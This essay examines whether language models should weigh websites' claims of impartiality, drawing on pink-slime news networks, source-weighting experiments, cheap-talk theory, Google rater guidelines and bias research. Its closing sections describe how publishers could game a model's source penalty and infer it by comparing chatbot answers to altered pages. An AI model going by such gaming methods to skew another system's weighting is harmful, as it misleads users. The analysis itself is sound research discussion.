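# Impartiality claims on web pages and how language models should weigh sources

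## What an impartiality claim is, and where a model weighs sources

An impartiality claim is a source's statement that it is neutral, unbiased, independent or nonpartisan. Publishers of news and research often put one on their "About" page. Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI search tools, on very large collections of web text that include such pages, and many models also fetch pages while answering a question. A model's answers therefore depend on how much weight it gives each source. It is an open question whether an impartiality claim should affect that weight.

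The wording of impartiality claims varies little. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency, promises "independence, integrity, and freedom from bias" in *The Trust Principles*, a text that dates back to 1941. The publisher of Mercer Times, a small American local-news site, promises "objective, data-driven information without political bias" in the site's *About Us*. The Wire by Acutus advertised "independent reporting", according to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*.

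The publishers differ much more than their impartiality claims do. Reuters supplies news to newspapers and broadcasters around the world. The Mercer Times belongs to Metric Media, a right-leaning network. NewsGuard's *Secretly Partisan-Funded Websites Posing as Independent Local News Sites* (2022) puts that network at 1,079 locally branded sites and also describes smaller networks of the same kind on the left. NewsGuard employs journalists to rate news outlets, and it gave Metric Media's network 32 points out of 100, against 100 for National Public Radio, as the San Diego broadcaster KPBS reported in *News watchdogs alarmed by proliferation of ‘pink slime’ sites in San Diego* (2024). An investigator at The Midas Project, a group that scrutinizes AI companies, found that AI had generated nearly all of The Wire's 94 articles and that the site's closest ties were to a public relations firm.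 PauseAI is an interested party, since it campaigns against AI development and the site had approached it for a hostile article. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) gives much the same account as PauseAI, but both rely on that one investigation. Such sites are cheap to produce, and Plagiarism Today reports that NewsGuard tracks over 3,700 AI spam news domains, up from 277 in June 2023.

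The Mercer Times sentence is also boilerplate, meaning stock wording that many sources repeat and that commits none of them to anything a reader could check. It appears word for word in NE North Dakota News' *About Us*, and KPBS found it on two San Diego sites.

### Claim, tone and commitment

An impartiality claim is easy to confuse with a neutral tone, which is a dispassionate style of writing. A page can have either one without the other, and neither guarantees that the publisher is neutral. Metric Media is a useful case because researchers have measured its output. Cordeiro, in *Micro-Targeted Pseudo-Local News*, used a word-list sentiment program to classify a sample of about 7,500 of the network's articles, mostly in summary form, and found roughly 62% neutral, 27% positive and 11% negative. This is a crude measure, since a word list can detect emotional vocabulary but not slant. Much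 of the material was also on subjects that gave little reason for emotional language. Royal and Napoli (2020), in *Local Journalism without Journalists?*, recorded around 217,000 stories from 999 of the network's sites over 78 days and judged 97% of them to be machine-generated, including more than 20,000 near-identical items on local gas prices.

The slant came mostly from the network's choice of subjects. In Georgia, Wisconsin and Arizona, where Donald Trump's campaign was contesting the 2020 presidential result, between 71% and 78% of the network's human-written stories were about electoral fraud, compared with a median of 16% in a randomly chosen group of other states. Royal and Napoli also describe 143 templated stories that each gave one Georgia county's rejection rate for absentee ballots and suggested that the rate was oddly low. Such stories can serve one side of a dispute even when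 their tone is flat.

A checkable commitment is a specific statement that outsiders can find to be false, such as the name of a funder or a corrections policy. Nobody could say exactly what event would refute the Reuters document's phrase "freedom from bias", but the same document describes a separate company with 14 to 18 trustees, whose consent Thomson Reuters must seek before any sale of the Reuters news business. A sale without that consent would be a plain breach. The arrangement protects control of the agency but does not certify any particular story.

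Even the Metric Media text makes specific statements that an outsider can check, whether or not they are true. Alongside the boilerplate, it promises "100% original reporting". In the winter of 2020–21, Royal and Napoli tagged about 2,500 of the network's items as press releases reproduced word for word. The text also names a nonprofit foundation as licensor. KPBS obtained that foundation's tax forms and found that it had paid millions of dollars to companies affiliated with the businessman who oversees the network.

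### Impartiality and accuracy

Impartiality is also distinct from accuracy, since a partisan source can be accurate and an impartial one can be wrong. McKenzie Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, told KPBS that Metric Media's one-sided content was not necessarily false, but that it misled voters by cherry-picking. The gas prices may well have been correct. An amateur weather station with a broken thermometer has no bias toward any side, but its readings are still wrong.

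To answer a question correctly, a model needs to know source reliability, which is how often a source's claims about a given kind of question are true. Reliability has to be judged separately for each kind of question, because the same network could score well on gas prices and badly on elections. It also doesn't count omissions. Royal and Napoli recount that when a water main burst in Mount Vernon, Ohio, shortly after Metric Media took over the town's newspaper, the paper failed to cover it for several days. That lapse wouldn't lower the paper's reliability, because it printed nothing false about the burst.

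An impartiality claim is therefore evidence of reliability only if sources that make the claim are more likely to be impartial, and impartial sources are more likely to be right about the question at hand. Either of these correlations may be weak.

### Where a source gains or loses weight

Developers first weigh sources before training begins, using quality filters. These are rules or classifiers that determine which documents enter the training collection, or how often. At this stage, a source's weight is its presence in the collection. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examines ten quality and language filters from the development of earlier models. Some drop every page that scores below a cutoff, while others remove pages that break fixed rules on length, repetition or symbols. The filter for GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, sampled pages according to their scores, so a low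 score made a page less likely to be included but did not exclude it. All ten filters assess each document separately, so a claim on a site's "About" page can affect whether that page is included, but it does not help the site's articles unless the publisher repeats it there.

Next, in pretraining, the model learns to predict text from the collection, and no step of the basic procedure assigns a score to a source. A source's weight here means how far the model's later answers follow its text. Repetition affects this weight. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) points to how strongly and how often a model encountered a fact in training as the factor that affects whether it resists a contradicting document, when it can draw on both its own knowledge and the document. *The SMeL Test* (2025) notes that a model in training often does not process several documents together, let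 alone several on one subject. It can therefore detect a contradiction between two documents only through what it has already learned, and that knowledge carries no clean record of where it came from. A model may thus process a publisher's claim of neutrality and the publisher's slanted articles at different times, with little to connect them.

The last point is retrieval, when a system fetches documents in response to a user's question and gives them to the model. Here, a source's weight is how far it moves the model's answer, and several groups have measured it. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked models a question with a numerical answer, told them that a named news outlet gave a different figure, and asked again. The outlet's weight is the distance between the two answers. They define source discernment as the correlation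 between that distance and the outlet's reliability, so a model shows discernment if it changes its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, placed four disagreeing sources in one message thread and computed an index for the source under study:

index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (figure from the source under study − average of the other sources)

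The index is 0 if the model's estimate matches the other sources and 1 if it matches the source in question. In one trial, the other sources put a company's customer retention at about 82% and an analyst put it at 49%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that it was between 52% and 55%, which gives an index between roughly 0.8 and 0.9.

When the answers are options rather than quantities, probabilities can show how a model weighs sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave models two conflicting tables about a fictional person or thing and recorded how the probability of each answer changed when the tables named their sources. All 13 models favored a table with a named source over one marked as having none.

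Models still draw on what they learned in training when they answer from retrieved documents. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) divides the influence on a model's correct answers among its own knowledge, the user's assertions and supplied documents. Across 54 combinations of model and question set, the model's own knowledge accounted for 44.3% of that influence on average. The figure was 77.1% for the GPT-4o family and 37.7% for the Llama family, both now old. A source that gained weight in training can therefore still influence answers when the supplied documents disagree with it.

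### How much a sign should change belief

These measures record how much weight a model does give. For how much it should give, the standard tool is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 60% corresponds to odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. The rule is then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

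The likelihood ratio is how common a sign is among reliable sources divided by how common it is among unreliable ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of sites are reliable, and that 50% of the reliable sites and 40% of the unreliable ones claim to be impartial. The ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.40 = 1.25. The claim therefore raises the odds that a site is reliable from 1.5 (60 ÷ 40) to 1.5 × 1.25 = 1.875, a probability of about 65%. Counting sites gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 sites, 300 reliable and 160 unreliable ones make the claim, and 300 out of 460 is about 65%. The absence of the claim is weak evidence that a site is unreliable. Since 300 reliable and 240 unreliable sites lack the claim, the probability that one of them is reliable is about 56%.

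The ratio doesn't depend on how common the claim is overall. If only 5% of reliable and 4% of unreliable sites made it, the ratio would still be 1.25. At a ratio of 1, the claim doesn't change the probability that the source is reliable, and below 1 it lowers that probability. If the 50% and 40% in the example were swapped, the claim would lower the probability from 60% to about 55%.

The ratio depends on which sites are counted. Suppose a single owner, operating at about the scale of Metric Media, adds 1,000 unreliable sites to the 1,000 above and puts the same claim on all of them. Now 1,160 of the 1,400 unreliable sites make the claim, or 83%, and the ratio falls from 1.25 to 0.6. The ratio also depends on what the reader already knows. Someone who knows a site's owner and record needs the ratio among sites that are alike in both, where the claim may add very little.

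### Four answers

There are four main answers to how much an impartiality claim should count. The first is to ignore it because it is cheap talk, a message that takes no effort to send, doesn't bind the sender and can't be checked directly. The second is to count it against the source, because publishers with something to hide have more reason to make it. The third is to credit only what outsiders can check, such as ownership rules or named funders, and give the rest of the self-description no weight. The fourth is to let the model learn the weight in training, since with enough text it might pick up the right one.

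Part of the disagreement depends on the likelihood ratio of the claim among real websites. A model should ignore the claim if the ratio is close to 1 and count it against the source if the ratio is well below 1. Crediting only what outsiders can check requires that somebody does the checking, and that unreliable sources avoid or break specific commitments more often than reliable sources do. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) gives a reason for listeners to be vigilant in general that also applies to this checking, which is that the major problem with what others tell us lies more in their interests and honesty than in their competence.

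Leaving the matter to training depends on the strongest assumptions. The filters must let through the evidence a model would need, the model must learn from it which sources are reliable, and it must then use that knowledge when it answers. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review from November, lists how to decide which conflicting source has authority first among its unresolved questions. A model can know which source is more reliable and still not use that knowledge. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave models the track records of two conflicting sources and then swapped the records. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, yet the swap had no effect on which source's account it chose. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time, and the swap completely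 reversed its choice.

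## The case for ignoring the claim

Almost every publisher gains if readers think it is impartial. A careful newspaper wants to be seen that way because it has worked for that reputation, and a public relations firm that runs a news site wants it because its articles then persuade more people. If both kinds of publisher have a reason to claim impartiality, and can do so freely and for free, they should make the claim about equally often. The likelihood ratio, which measures how far a sign should move belief, is then 1, meaning the claim should not move belief at all.

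In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sites, 600 are reliable, 400 are not, and 80% of each group claim to be impartial. The claim then appears on 480 reliable sites and 320 unreliable ones, so 60% of the sites that make it are reliable, the same share as in the full set. Of the 200 sites that don't make the claim, 120 are reliable, which is also 60%. The case for ignoring the claim therefore holds even when some sites don't make it, as long as they omit it for reasons unrelated to reliability, such as using a web template with no "About" page.

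Small departures from equal rates hardly matter. If 82% of the reliable sites and 78% of the unreliable ones made the claim, 61% of the sites making it would be reliable. The claim can't be strong evidence of reliability as long as 80% of unreliable sites make it. Even if every reliable site made it too, only 600 of the 920 sites making the claim, or 65%, would be reliable.

A language model that ignores a site's claim to be impartial still judges the site by everything else it knows. If the site was 60% likely to be reliable before the model read the claim, it stays at 60% afterward. This can be tested by deleting the claim from the page and checking whether the model's answer stays the same.

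### A model of cheap talk

The example assumes that reliable and unreliable sites behave alike, and economists have a theory of when they would. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) describes a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender transmits a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The message affects them only through that action. The receiver correctly works out when the sender would use each message and interprets it accordingly, and the sender chooses a message knowing how the receiver will interpret it.

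In the standard case, the sender's private knowledge, called the state, is a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the action to equal the state. The sender wants it to equal the state plus a fixed amount b, the sender's bias. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the action and what that party wanted:

receiver's loss = (action − state)²

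sender's loss = (action − state − b)²

If b is 0.1, the receiver can't rely on exact reports. If the receiver believed every report, a sender who knew the state was 0.5 would report 0.6 and get the action it wanted. The receiver would foresee this and discount the report, and the sender would then exaggerate more.

A vaguer message can survive. Suppose the sender reports only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at x. On hearing "low", the receiver knows that the state lies between 0 and x, and does best to pick the middle, x/2. On hearing "high", the receiver picks (1 + x)/2. The arrangement holds only if a sender exactly on the line has no preference between the two messages, which means that the action it wants, x + b, must lie halfway between the two actions on offer:

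x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], so x = ½ − 2b

With b at 0.1, the line falls at 0.3 and the two actions are 0.15 and 0.65. A sender at 0.2 wants an action of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it has no reason to lie and reports "low". Even this crude message cuts the receiver's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031. A message with three or more categories would not be credible at this bias, because each category has to be wider than the one below it by 4b, or 0.4 here, and even three would not fit in the range from 0 to 1.

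When b reaches 1/4, the line reaches 0 and the "low" category disappears, so the receiver learns nothing at that bias or any larger one. The sender can convey more when the bias is smaller. At 0.05, for example, three categories are credible, with lines at about 0.13 and 0.47. Crawford and Sobel proved a general version, in which the sender reveals only which of several intervals the state lies in. They also showed, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that these interval equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

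Even when the sender's bias is small, communication can fail. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of lecture slides, notes that every game of this kind has a "babbling equilibrium", in which the messages carry no information. The receiver ignores the messages, so the sender has no reason to choose them with care, which makes the receiver right to ignore them. This fairly describes boilerplate such as the Mercer Times sentence, which nobody chose to fit that particular site.

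### From the model to a website

When a website describes itself, the state can stand for the site's reliability, and the action for how much weight a reader or a language model gives it. The bias is then the extra weight the publisher wants beyond what the site's reliability warrants. On this reading, a publisher with a bias of 0.1 could credibly admit that its site is in the bottom 30% for reliability, but a publisher with a bias of 0.25 or more could not credibly say anything about how reliable its site is.

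The fit is poor in several places, most importantly in what the sender wants. In the standard case, a publisher with a bias of 0.1 whose site has a reliability of 0.2 wants a weight of 0.3 and would be unhappy with 0.9. Probably few publishers are like that. One that sells advertising or political influence presumably wants as much trust as it can get, however reliable its site is. According to the MIT slides, no equilibrium is informative if the sender always wants the same action from the receiver. This more realistic assumption therefore strengthens the case for ignoring the claim.

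The model also assumes that the receiver knows the sender's bias and is unsure only of the state. A reader who arrives at an unfamiliar site knows neither. A publisher that claims to be impartial is largely reporting that its own bias, b, is zero, and publishers with a large b have an obvious reason to report the same.

Relying on the claim also means assuming that editors know whether they are impartial. They may be sincerely mistaken about their own slant, and a sincere claim can't give readers knowledge that the editors don't have. So even if every publisher meant what it wrote, the claim would not be a good guide to reliability.

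A reader could complain about a false claim of impartiality, or a journalist could expose it, but that faint risk does little to make a vague claim credible. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) models a sender who can use both messages that carry no penalty for lying and messages that carry one. As the penalty approaches zero, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk, in which lying has no penalty at all. This reasoning does not apply to a specific statement that would carry a large penalty if false.

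### When the track record is known

A separate argument for ignoring the claim works even if reliable sites make it more often. Once someone has checked a site's past articles, the claim may add nothing to what that record already shows. If so, the record "screens off" the claim.

The table describes another 1,000 invented sites, half with a good record and half with a poor one. Sites with good records claim to be impartial more often (80%, compared with 40% of sites with poor records), perhaps because more of them are established newsrooms with a full "About" page. But among sites with the same record, reliable and unreliable ones make the claim equally often.

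| Past record | Sites | Reliable sites | Sites making the claim | Reliable sites among claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 500 | 450 (90%) | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| Poor | 500 | 150 (30%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 600 | 420 (70%) |

A reader who knows nothing about a site's record should give the claim some weight, because it raises the probability that the site is reliable from 60% to 70%. For a reader who knows the record, the probability is 90% if the record is good and 30% if it is poor, with or without the claim. This is because the claim is informative only as a rough substitute for the record.

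A source's track record can make its claim of impartiality redundant, but only if the record is informative about the topic at hand. A record of accuracy on gas prices doesn't make the claim redundant for elections, and a site launched last month has no record at all. So a model should have little use for the self-description of a source as widely known as Reuters. Thousands of new AI-generated sites lack such a record, and the case for ignoring their claims has to rest on the arguments that biased and impartial sites claim impartiality at equal rates and that any site can easily make the claim, whether or not it is true.

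### What Google tells its raters

Google faces much the same question when it instructs its search quality raters, who judge web pages by hand. It uses their ratings to measure how well its search works and as examples for improving it, but the ratings don't move individual pages up or down in the results. Google's *General Guidelines* (September 11, 2025) let raters use a site's "About us" page only as a starting point. They tell raters to be "skeptical of claims that websites make about themselves," particularly where there is a clear conflict of interest.

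Google requires raters to research a site's reputation for every page-quality task and suggests searches that leave out the site's own pages. To research IBM, for example, a rater would search for the company's name and exclude results from ibm.com. News articles, Wikipedia entries, expert recommendations and forum discussions can count as evidence, but the company's own social media pages do not count as independent.

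Google's instructions on reputation give no formal rule for when a site's account of itself conflicts with outside sources, but the worked examples clearly favor the outside sources. In one, a store selling children's jungle gyms looks fine, but reviewers on several other sites describe sending money and receiving nothing, and a news article reports financial fraud. Google wants every page on that site to get the lowest rating. In another, a newspaper's homepage earns a high rating partly for its "positive reputation for its objective reporting". Google credits the paper's objectivity because other people vouch for it, and the explanation of the rating doesn't mention anything the paper says about itself.

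Google penalizes some self-descriptions instead of ignoring them all. It asks raters to give a low rating for an exaggerated or mildly misleading self-description and the lowest rating for a deliberately misleading one. Its examples of deception include a page that claims to offer an independent review but exists only to make money for its owner, and a site that looks like a news source but publishes articles meant to manipulate readers for somebody's political or financial benefit. A claim of independence can therefore lower a site's rating, but only if the rater finds that it is false, either from outside sources or by comparing the site's description with its content. If a rater finds no outside information about a small site, Google doesn't count that for or against the site's quality and asks the rater to pay extra attention to the other evidence.

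The guidelines set out what Google considers good judgment, but they include no test of whether raters who follow them judge sites correctly. They also don't describe how the search engine works, a point John Mueller of Google made in May 2026 (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google: Search Quality Raters Guidelines Not A Guide For Search Rankings*, 2026).

### Partly shared interests

But cheap talk often does inform people. A stranger who gives directions has no reason to mislead, and the listener is right to follow them. Farrell and Rabin, in a 1996 survey of the theory, suspected that most information sharing doesn't happen through costly signals. According to the MIT slides, a theme of cheap talk models is likewise that some alignment of interests "exists more often than one might think". A cheap talk message is therefore worthless only if the sender wants the same response whatever the truth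 is, or at least has a large enough bias.

Some publishers don't want to seem neutral. A campaign group or a party magazine attracts supporters by announcing its position, which also helps the reader. If 50 of the original 600 reliable sites and 100 of the 400 unreliable ones openly declare a slant, and all the others claim to be impartial, then 550 reliable and 300 unreliable sites make the claim. The probability that a site making the claim is reliable rises from 60% to about 65%. The claim carries some information here because it shows that a site isn't one of the openly partisan ones.

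This exception is real but limited. The gain depends on the assumption that openly partisan sites are less reliable than the rest. If 60% of them were reliable, like the sites as a whole, the claim would again be uninformative. Openly partisan sites are also easy to judge without the claim. The unreliable sites that do claim impartiality are the ones whose owners want readers to think they are neutral, and the claim doesn't help distinguish them from reliable sites.

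### When the claim is missing

Another objection is that the absence of the claim can be strong evidence that a site is unreliable. Suppose that 99% of 600 reliable sites and 90% of 400 unreliable ones claim to be impartial. Making the claim is almost no evidence of reliability, since 594 of the 954 sites that make it are reliable, or 62%, compared with 60% of all sites. But only 6 of the 46 sites that don't make it are reliable, or 13%. A reader who ignored the claim would miss this evidence, although it would apply to fewer than one site in twenty.

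A well-developed theory holds that silence is revealing when senders can withhold information but can't lie. Kartik's later *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models of this kind, which go back to 1981, with cheap talk. If impartial sites could prove their impartiality, they would have every reason to do so, and readers could reasonably suspect any site that kept quiet. But an impartiality claim proves nothing, because a biased publisher can make it as easily as anyone else. If readers or language models began to mark sites down for omitting the claim, publishers would only have to paste it in, and the difference in rates would shrink.

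Google does give its lowest rating to pages that could affect someone's health, money or safety if they include no information about who is responsible for them. A rater can look up a named person or organization, but has nothing to look up when a page only claims to be "unbiased".

It is also unclear whether a missing impartiality claim should count for or against a site. An established scientific journal or a national statistics office may see no need to call itself unbiased. If the two rates in the example were swapped, so that 90% of reliable sites and 99% of unreliable ones made the claim, 60 of the 64 sites without it (94%) would be reliable. Only measurements of real sites could show which pattern is closer to the truth. Even with those measurements, a language model often couldn't tell whether the claim was missing, because a system that retrieves a single article usually doesn't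 retrieve the site's "About" page, where the publisher may well have made the claim.

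## The case for counting the claim against the source

A national statistics office has little need to call itself unbiased because few people doubt it, but the owner of a site that looks like an industry front has a strong reason to call it independent. If publishers mostly claim impartiality when readers might doubt it, and those doubts are usually right, the claim is a warning sign.

The argument is that any publisher can easily claim to be impartial, but some gain more from the claim than others. A newspaper with a strong reputation gains almost nothing by calling itself impartial, and may leave the claim out because it doesn't care or because the claim sounds defensive. A site without such a reputation has little else to offer a reader who wonders whether to trust it.

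Suppose again that 600 of 1,000 sites are reliable, but that 30% of the reliable sites and 60% of the unreliable ones claim to be impartial. Then 180 reliable and 240 unreliable sites make the claim, so a site that makes it has a 43% chance of being reliable, down from 60%. Of the 580 sites that don't make it, 420, or 72%, are reliable. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 for the claim and 1.75 for its absence.

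A smaller gap between the rates at which unreliable and reliable sites claim impartiality would justify a smaller penalty, and there are reasons to expect a smaller gap. An honest new site lacks a reputation just as a dishonest one does, and has the same reason to vouch for itself. Outlets that cover elections or wars also attract accusations of bias however careful they are, while a site about gas prices rarely does. If political sites are less reliable on average, the claim could be more common among unreliable sites overall without helping a model tell reliable political sites from unreliable ones. And if a model has already marked a site down for another reason, such as being run by a public relations firm, marking it down again for its claim may count the same evidence twice.

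The rise to 72% is also a problem. A spam site with no description of itself would gain 12 percentage points. So would any site whose "About" page the retrieval system didn't fetch, if the model assumed the site made no claim.

### Sincere claims and the bias blind spot

Some publishers know their own slant, but many editors who claim impartiality presumably mean it. They may still have a "bias blind spot", the tendency to see bias in other people more readily than in oneself. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross asked 24 Stanford students to rate, from 1 to 9, how strongly they and the average American showed eight well-documented biases. The students gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Thirty students in the next year's class compared themselves with their classmates instead, and the gap narrowed to 5.05 against 5.85. They did not rate themselves better on failings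 that people notice in themselves sooner or later, such as procrastination.

In another study, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average Stanford student across six traits, including objectivity. Pronin and colleagues then told them that 70–80% of people rate themselves this way and asked how an objective measure would score them. Only 24% of the 79 accepted that they had rated themselves too highly, while 63% stood by their ratings and 13% thought they had been too modest. Some of them were surely right, since many members of any group are above its average, but 79 out of 91 is too many for all of them to be right.

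*Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot* (Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross, 2005) found that people admit to bias more readily in the abstract than in any specific instance. People also tend to think their own personal connection to an issue gives them insight, but that the same kind of connection biases someone who disagrees with them. The owner of an energy company who also runs an energy news site might sincerely describe the site as independent and well informed.

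All this is a good reason not to give a source credit for sincerity, but it doesn't justify a penalty. If nearly everyone feels impartial, biased and unbiased editors will make sincere claims of impartiality at about the same rate, and the likelihood ratio will be close to 1. A penalty would be justified only if people with a high opinion of their own objectivity were more biased than other people, and the evidence for that is thin. doc.surf's *Bias blind spot*, an encyclopedia entry and not a strong source, describes initial findings that people who did well on tests of decision-making were no more or less prone to the blind spot than people who did badly. It also reports that the blind spot does appear to make people more susceptible to related biases.

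### Does feeling objective make people less fair?

Uhlmann and Cohen (2007) reported that feeling objective can make people more biased, which would support penalizing a source for claiming impartiality. They prompted people to think of themselves as objective and then had them evaluate job applicants. Men who held strong gender stereotypes rated male applicants above female ones. The proposed explanation is that people who feel objective trust whatever comes to mind, including their stereotypes.

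Lindner, Graser and Nosek (2014), in *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity*, tested the same idea on age with 1,590 participants. Each judged a man, listed as either 31 or 54, who was applying to be marketing manager at a trendy company. One group first rated their agreement with five statements such as "My decision making is rational and objective". On a six-point scale, this group gave the younger man 4.23 and the older man 3.95. A control group, which filled in its questionnaire only after judging him, gave 4.00 to the younger man and 4.07 to the older.

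The experiment loosely resembles a publisher declaring itself objective and then deciding what to print, and the result seems to favor penalizing sources that make the claim. But a third group began with statements such as "My decision making can be influenced by my personal biases", and its members preferred the younger man almost as much, by 4.18 to 3.97. Lindner and colleagues suggest that both questionnaires reinforced a sense of objectivity, because 96% of participants agreed at least slightly that they were objective and only 47% agreed that they could be biased. This explanation may be right, but it was made after the results were known. The objectivity questionnaire also did not change people's opinion of their own objectivity, which was 1.38, compared with 1.39 in the control group, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

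Another part of the experiment tested boilerplate more directly. Some participants read a stock sentence reminding them that hiring managers must obey laws against discrimination, including age discrimination. They became slightly more willing to hire anyone, with an average rating of 4.13 instead of 4.01. They also said that age had mattered less to their decision, but their preference for the younger man did not shrink.

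Attempts to replicate the original finding have failed. *Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions* reports that one of Uhlmann and Cohen's experiments produced no significant effects when repeated with male university students in Japan. In a larger replication elsewhere, male evaluators favored female applicants, and favored them more when the researchers had made them feel objective, which reverses the original pattern.

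Even a solid result would not directly show how publishers that claim objectivity differ from those that don't, which is what matters when a model weighs a source. The researchers chose at random who would think about their own objectivity, but publishers decide for themselves whether to claim it.

### How listeners react to disclaimers

Everyday experience and some experiments suggest that denials can backfire. In *I Don't Mean to Sound Arrogant, but…*, El-Alayli, Myers and colleagues found that speakers who deny being arrogant before making a remark can seem more arrogant to listeners. They found similar results for laziness and selfishness. Of five explanations they examined, the best supported was that a disclaimer leads listeners to expect the trait, and they then find what they expect. By the same mechanism, a reader who has just seen the words "without political bias" might start looking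 for political bias.

Other phrases of this kind seem to help the speaker. In *The Use of Dispreferred Markers in Word of Mouth Communication*, Hamilton, Vohs and McGill (2014) ran five experiments on phrases that soften bad news, such as "I'll be honest" in a customer review. They raise the possibility that these phrases make shoppers willing to pay more for a product and make its brand seem more likable and sincere. "I'll be honest" is closer to an impartiality claim than "I don't mean to sound arrogant" is, because the speaker asserts a virtue instead of denying a fault. But the reviewer then says something unwelcome, which may be why the phrase sounds honest, whereas a publisher's claim of impartiality usually comes with no such admission.

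The direction of the effect may depend on what the listener already thinks of the speaker. Wald (2023), in a conference poster, proposes that speakers who admit a shortcoming before praising themselves seem more self-aware and sincere. This should help speakers with low credibility, while speakers the audience already regards well should gain nothing or even lose. If impartiality claims worked the same way, they would help dubious sites with human readers but do nothing for respected ones. Dubious sites would then have more reason to make the claim, which is an assumption of the warning-sign argument.

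None of these experiments tests an impartiality claim by a news outlet. A direct test would show people the same article with and without the publisher's sentence about its neutrality and record how much they believe the article. That would measure only the sentence's effect on readers, whose suspicion or reassurance may be mistaken. Whether the claim is a warning sign depends on which sites make it.

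### Publishers with a duty to be impartial

Some sources call themselves impartial because they have promised to be, or because the law requires it. The BBC's Royal Charter lists impartial news and information as the first of its public purposes, and Reuters commits to freedom from bias in its Trust Principles. Critics accuse the BBC of bias, often from both sides at once, but it would have to present itself as impartial even if they didn't.

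Penalizing every claim would mark these publishers down for no good reason. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 sites in the example have such a duty, 45 of those 50 are reliable, and all 50 make the claim. Because they all make it, the claim doesn't distinguish the 45 reliable sites from the other 5, and the probability that each is reliable should stay at 90%. A model that halved the odds whenever it saw the claim would lower that probability to 82%.

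Exempting these sites makes the claim a stronger warning sign for the rest. Of the other 950 sites, 555 (58%) are reliable. The claim appears on 135 of the reliable sites and 235 of the unreliable ones, so a site that makes it freely has a 36% chance of being reliable, compared with 43% when both kinds of claim are counted together. The objection therefore rules out a flat penalty, but not one limited to publishers that volunteer the claim.

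A model would have to know which publishers are bound by a charter. It couldn't rely on a site's own statement, because anyone can write one. A charter duty also proves little about whether a publisher fulfils it, since a state broadcaster that takes orders from a government may have much the same wording in its founding law.

### When publishers know about the penalty

The most serious difficulty is that publishers can change their pages in response. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school starts to admit children on that basis, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. The number of books predicts success only while parents have no reason to change it.

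"Strategic Classification" models this as a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each case. "Contestant" sees the rule and may give up points to alter the case before Jury applies the rule. Jury wants the outcome to match what the case deserved before the alteration. Contestant scores 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so it will give up anything less than 2 points to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

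If each book costs 0.01, a family will buy up to almost 200 books to get in. A school that wants homes with at least 300 books can therefore set the bar at about 500, which a family with 300 will reach and a family with 200 won't. Jury handles gaming here by setting the bar higher than a family with too few books would pay to reach. Raising the bar doesn't work for an impartiality claim, because deleting a sentence takes almost no effort and there is no way to delete it more thoroughly.

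A crude rule would be to trust every site except those that claim to be impartial. With the original numbers, this rule is right about 660 sites, made up of 420 reliable sites that don't make the claim and 240 unreliable sites that do. Trusting every site would be right about 600. The table shows how the rule's accuracy falls if unreliable sites learn of it and drop the claim while reliable sites carry on as before.

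| Unreliable sites making the claim | Chance that a site making the claim is reliable | Sites the rule judges correctly, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 240 (60%) | 43% | 660 |
| 120 (30%) | 60% | 540 |
| 40 (10%) | 82% | 460 |

Once unreliable sites have cut their use of the claim from 60% to 30%, the likelihood ratio returns to 1 and the rule does worse than trusting everyone. If they cut it further, the claim becomes a sign of reliability, and the rule penalizes mostly reliable sites. A developer could notice this and reverse the rule, but the unreliable sites could then put the claim back. Language models are vulnerable to this because, like Jury, they move first. What a model learned in training stays fixed until someone updates it, while a publisher can edit a page in a minute, and some publishers already write with AI search in mind.

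Publishers might keep the claim of impartiality if it helps them more with human readers than the penalty hurts them with machines. Hardt and colleagues tested a classifier designed to account for gaming on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard one even when spammers did only a little gaming. They also pointed out that a spammer who wants people to click on a harmful link can't remove the link without defeating the purpose of the message. A site that poses as a neutral local newspaper may need its claim in somewhat the same way, though it could probably keep up the pose with its name and layout alone.

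Keeping the penalty secret would help only for a while. Hardt and colleagues note that a classifier's details can leak and that outsiders can often infer them from its decisions. For example, a publisher could ask a chatbot the same question with two versions of a page and compare the answers.

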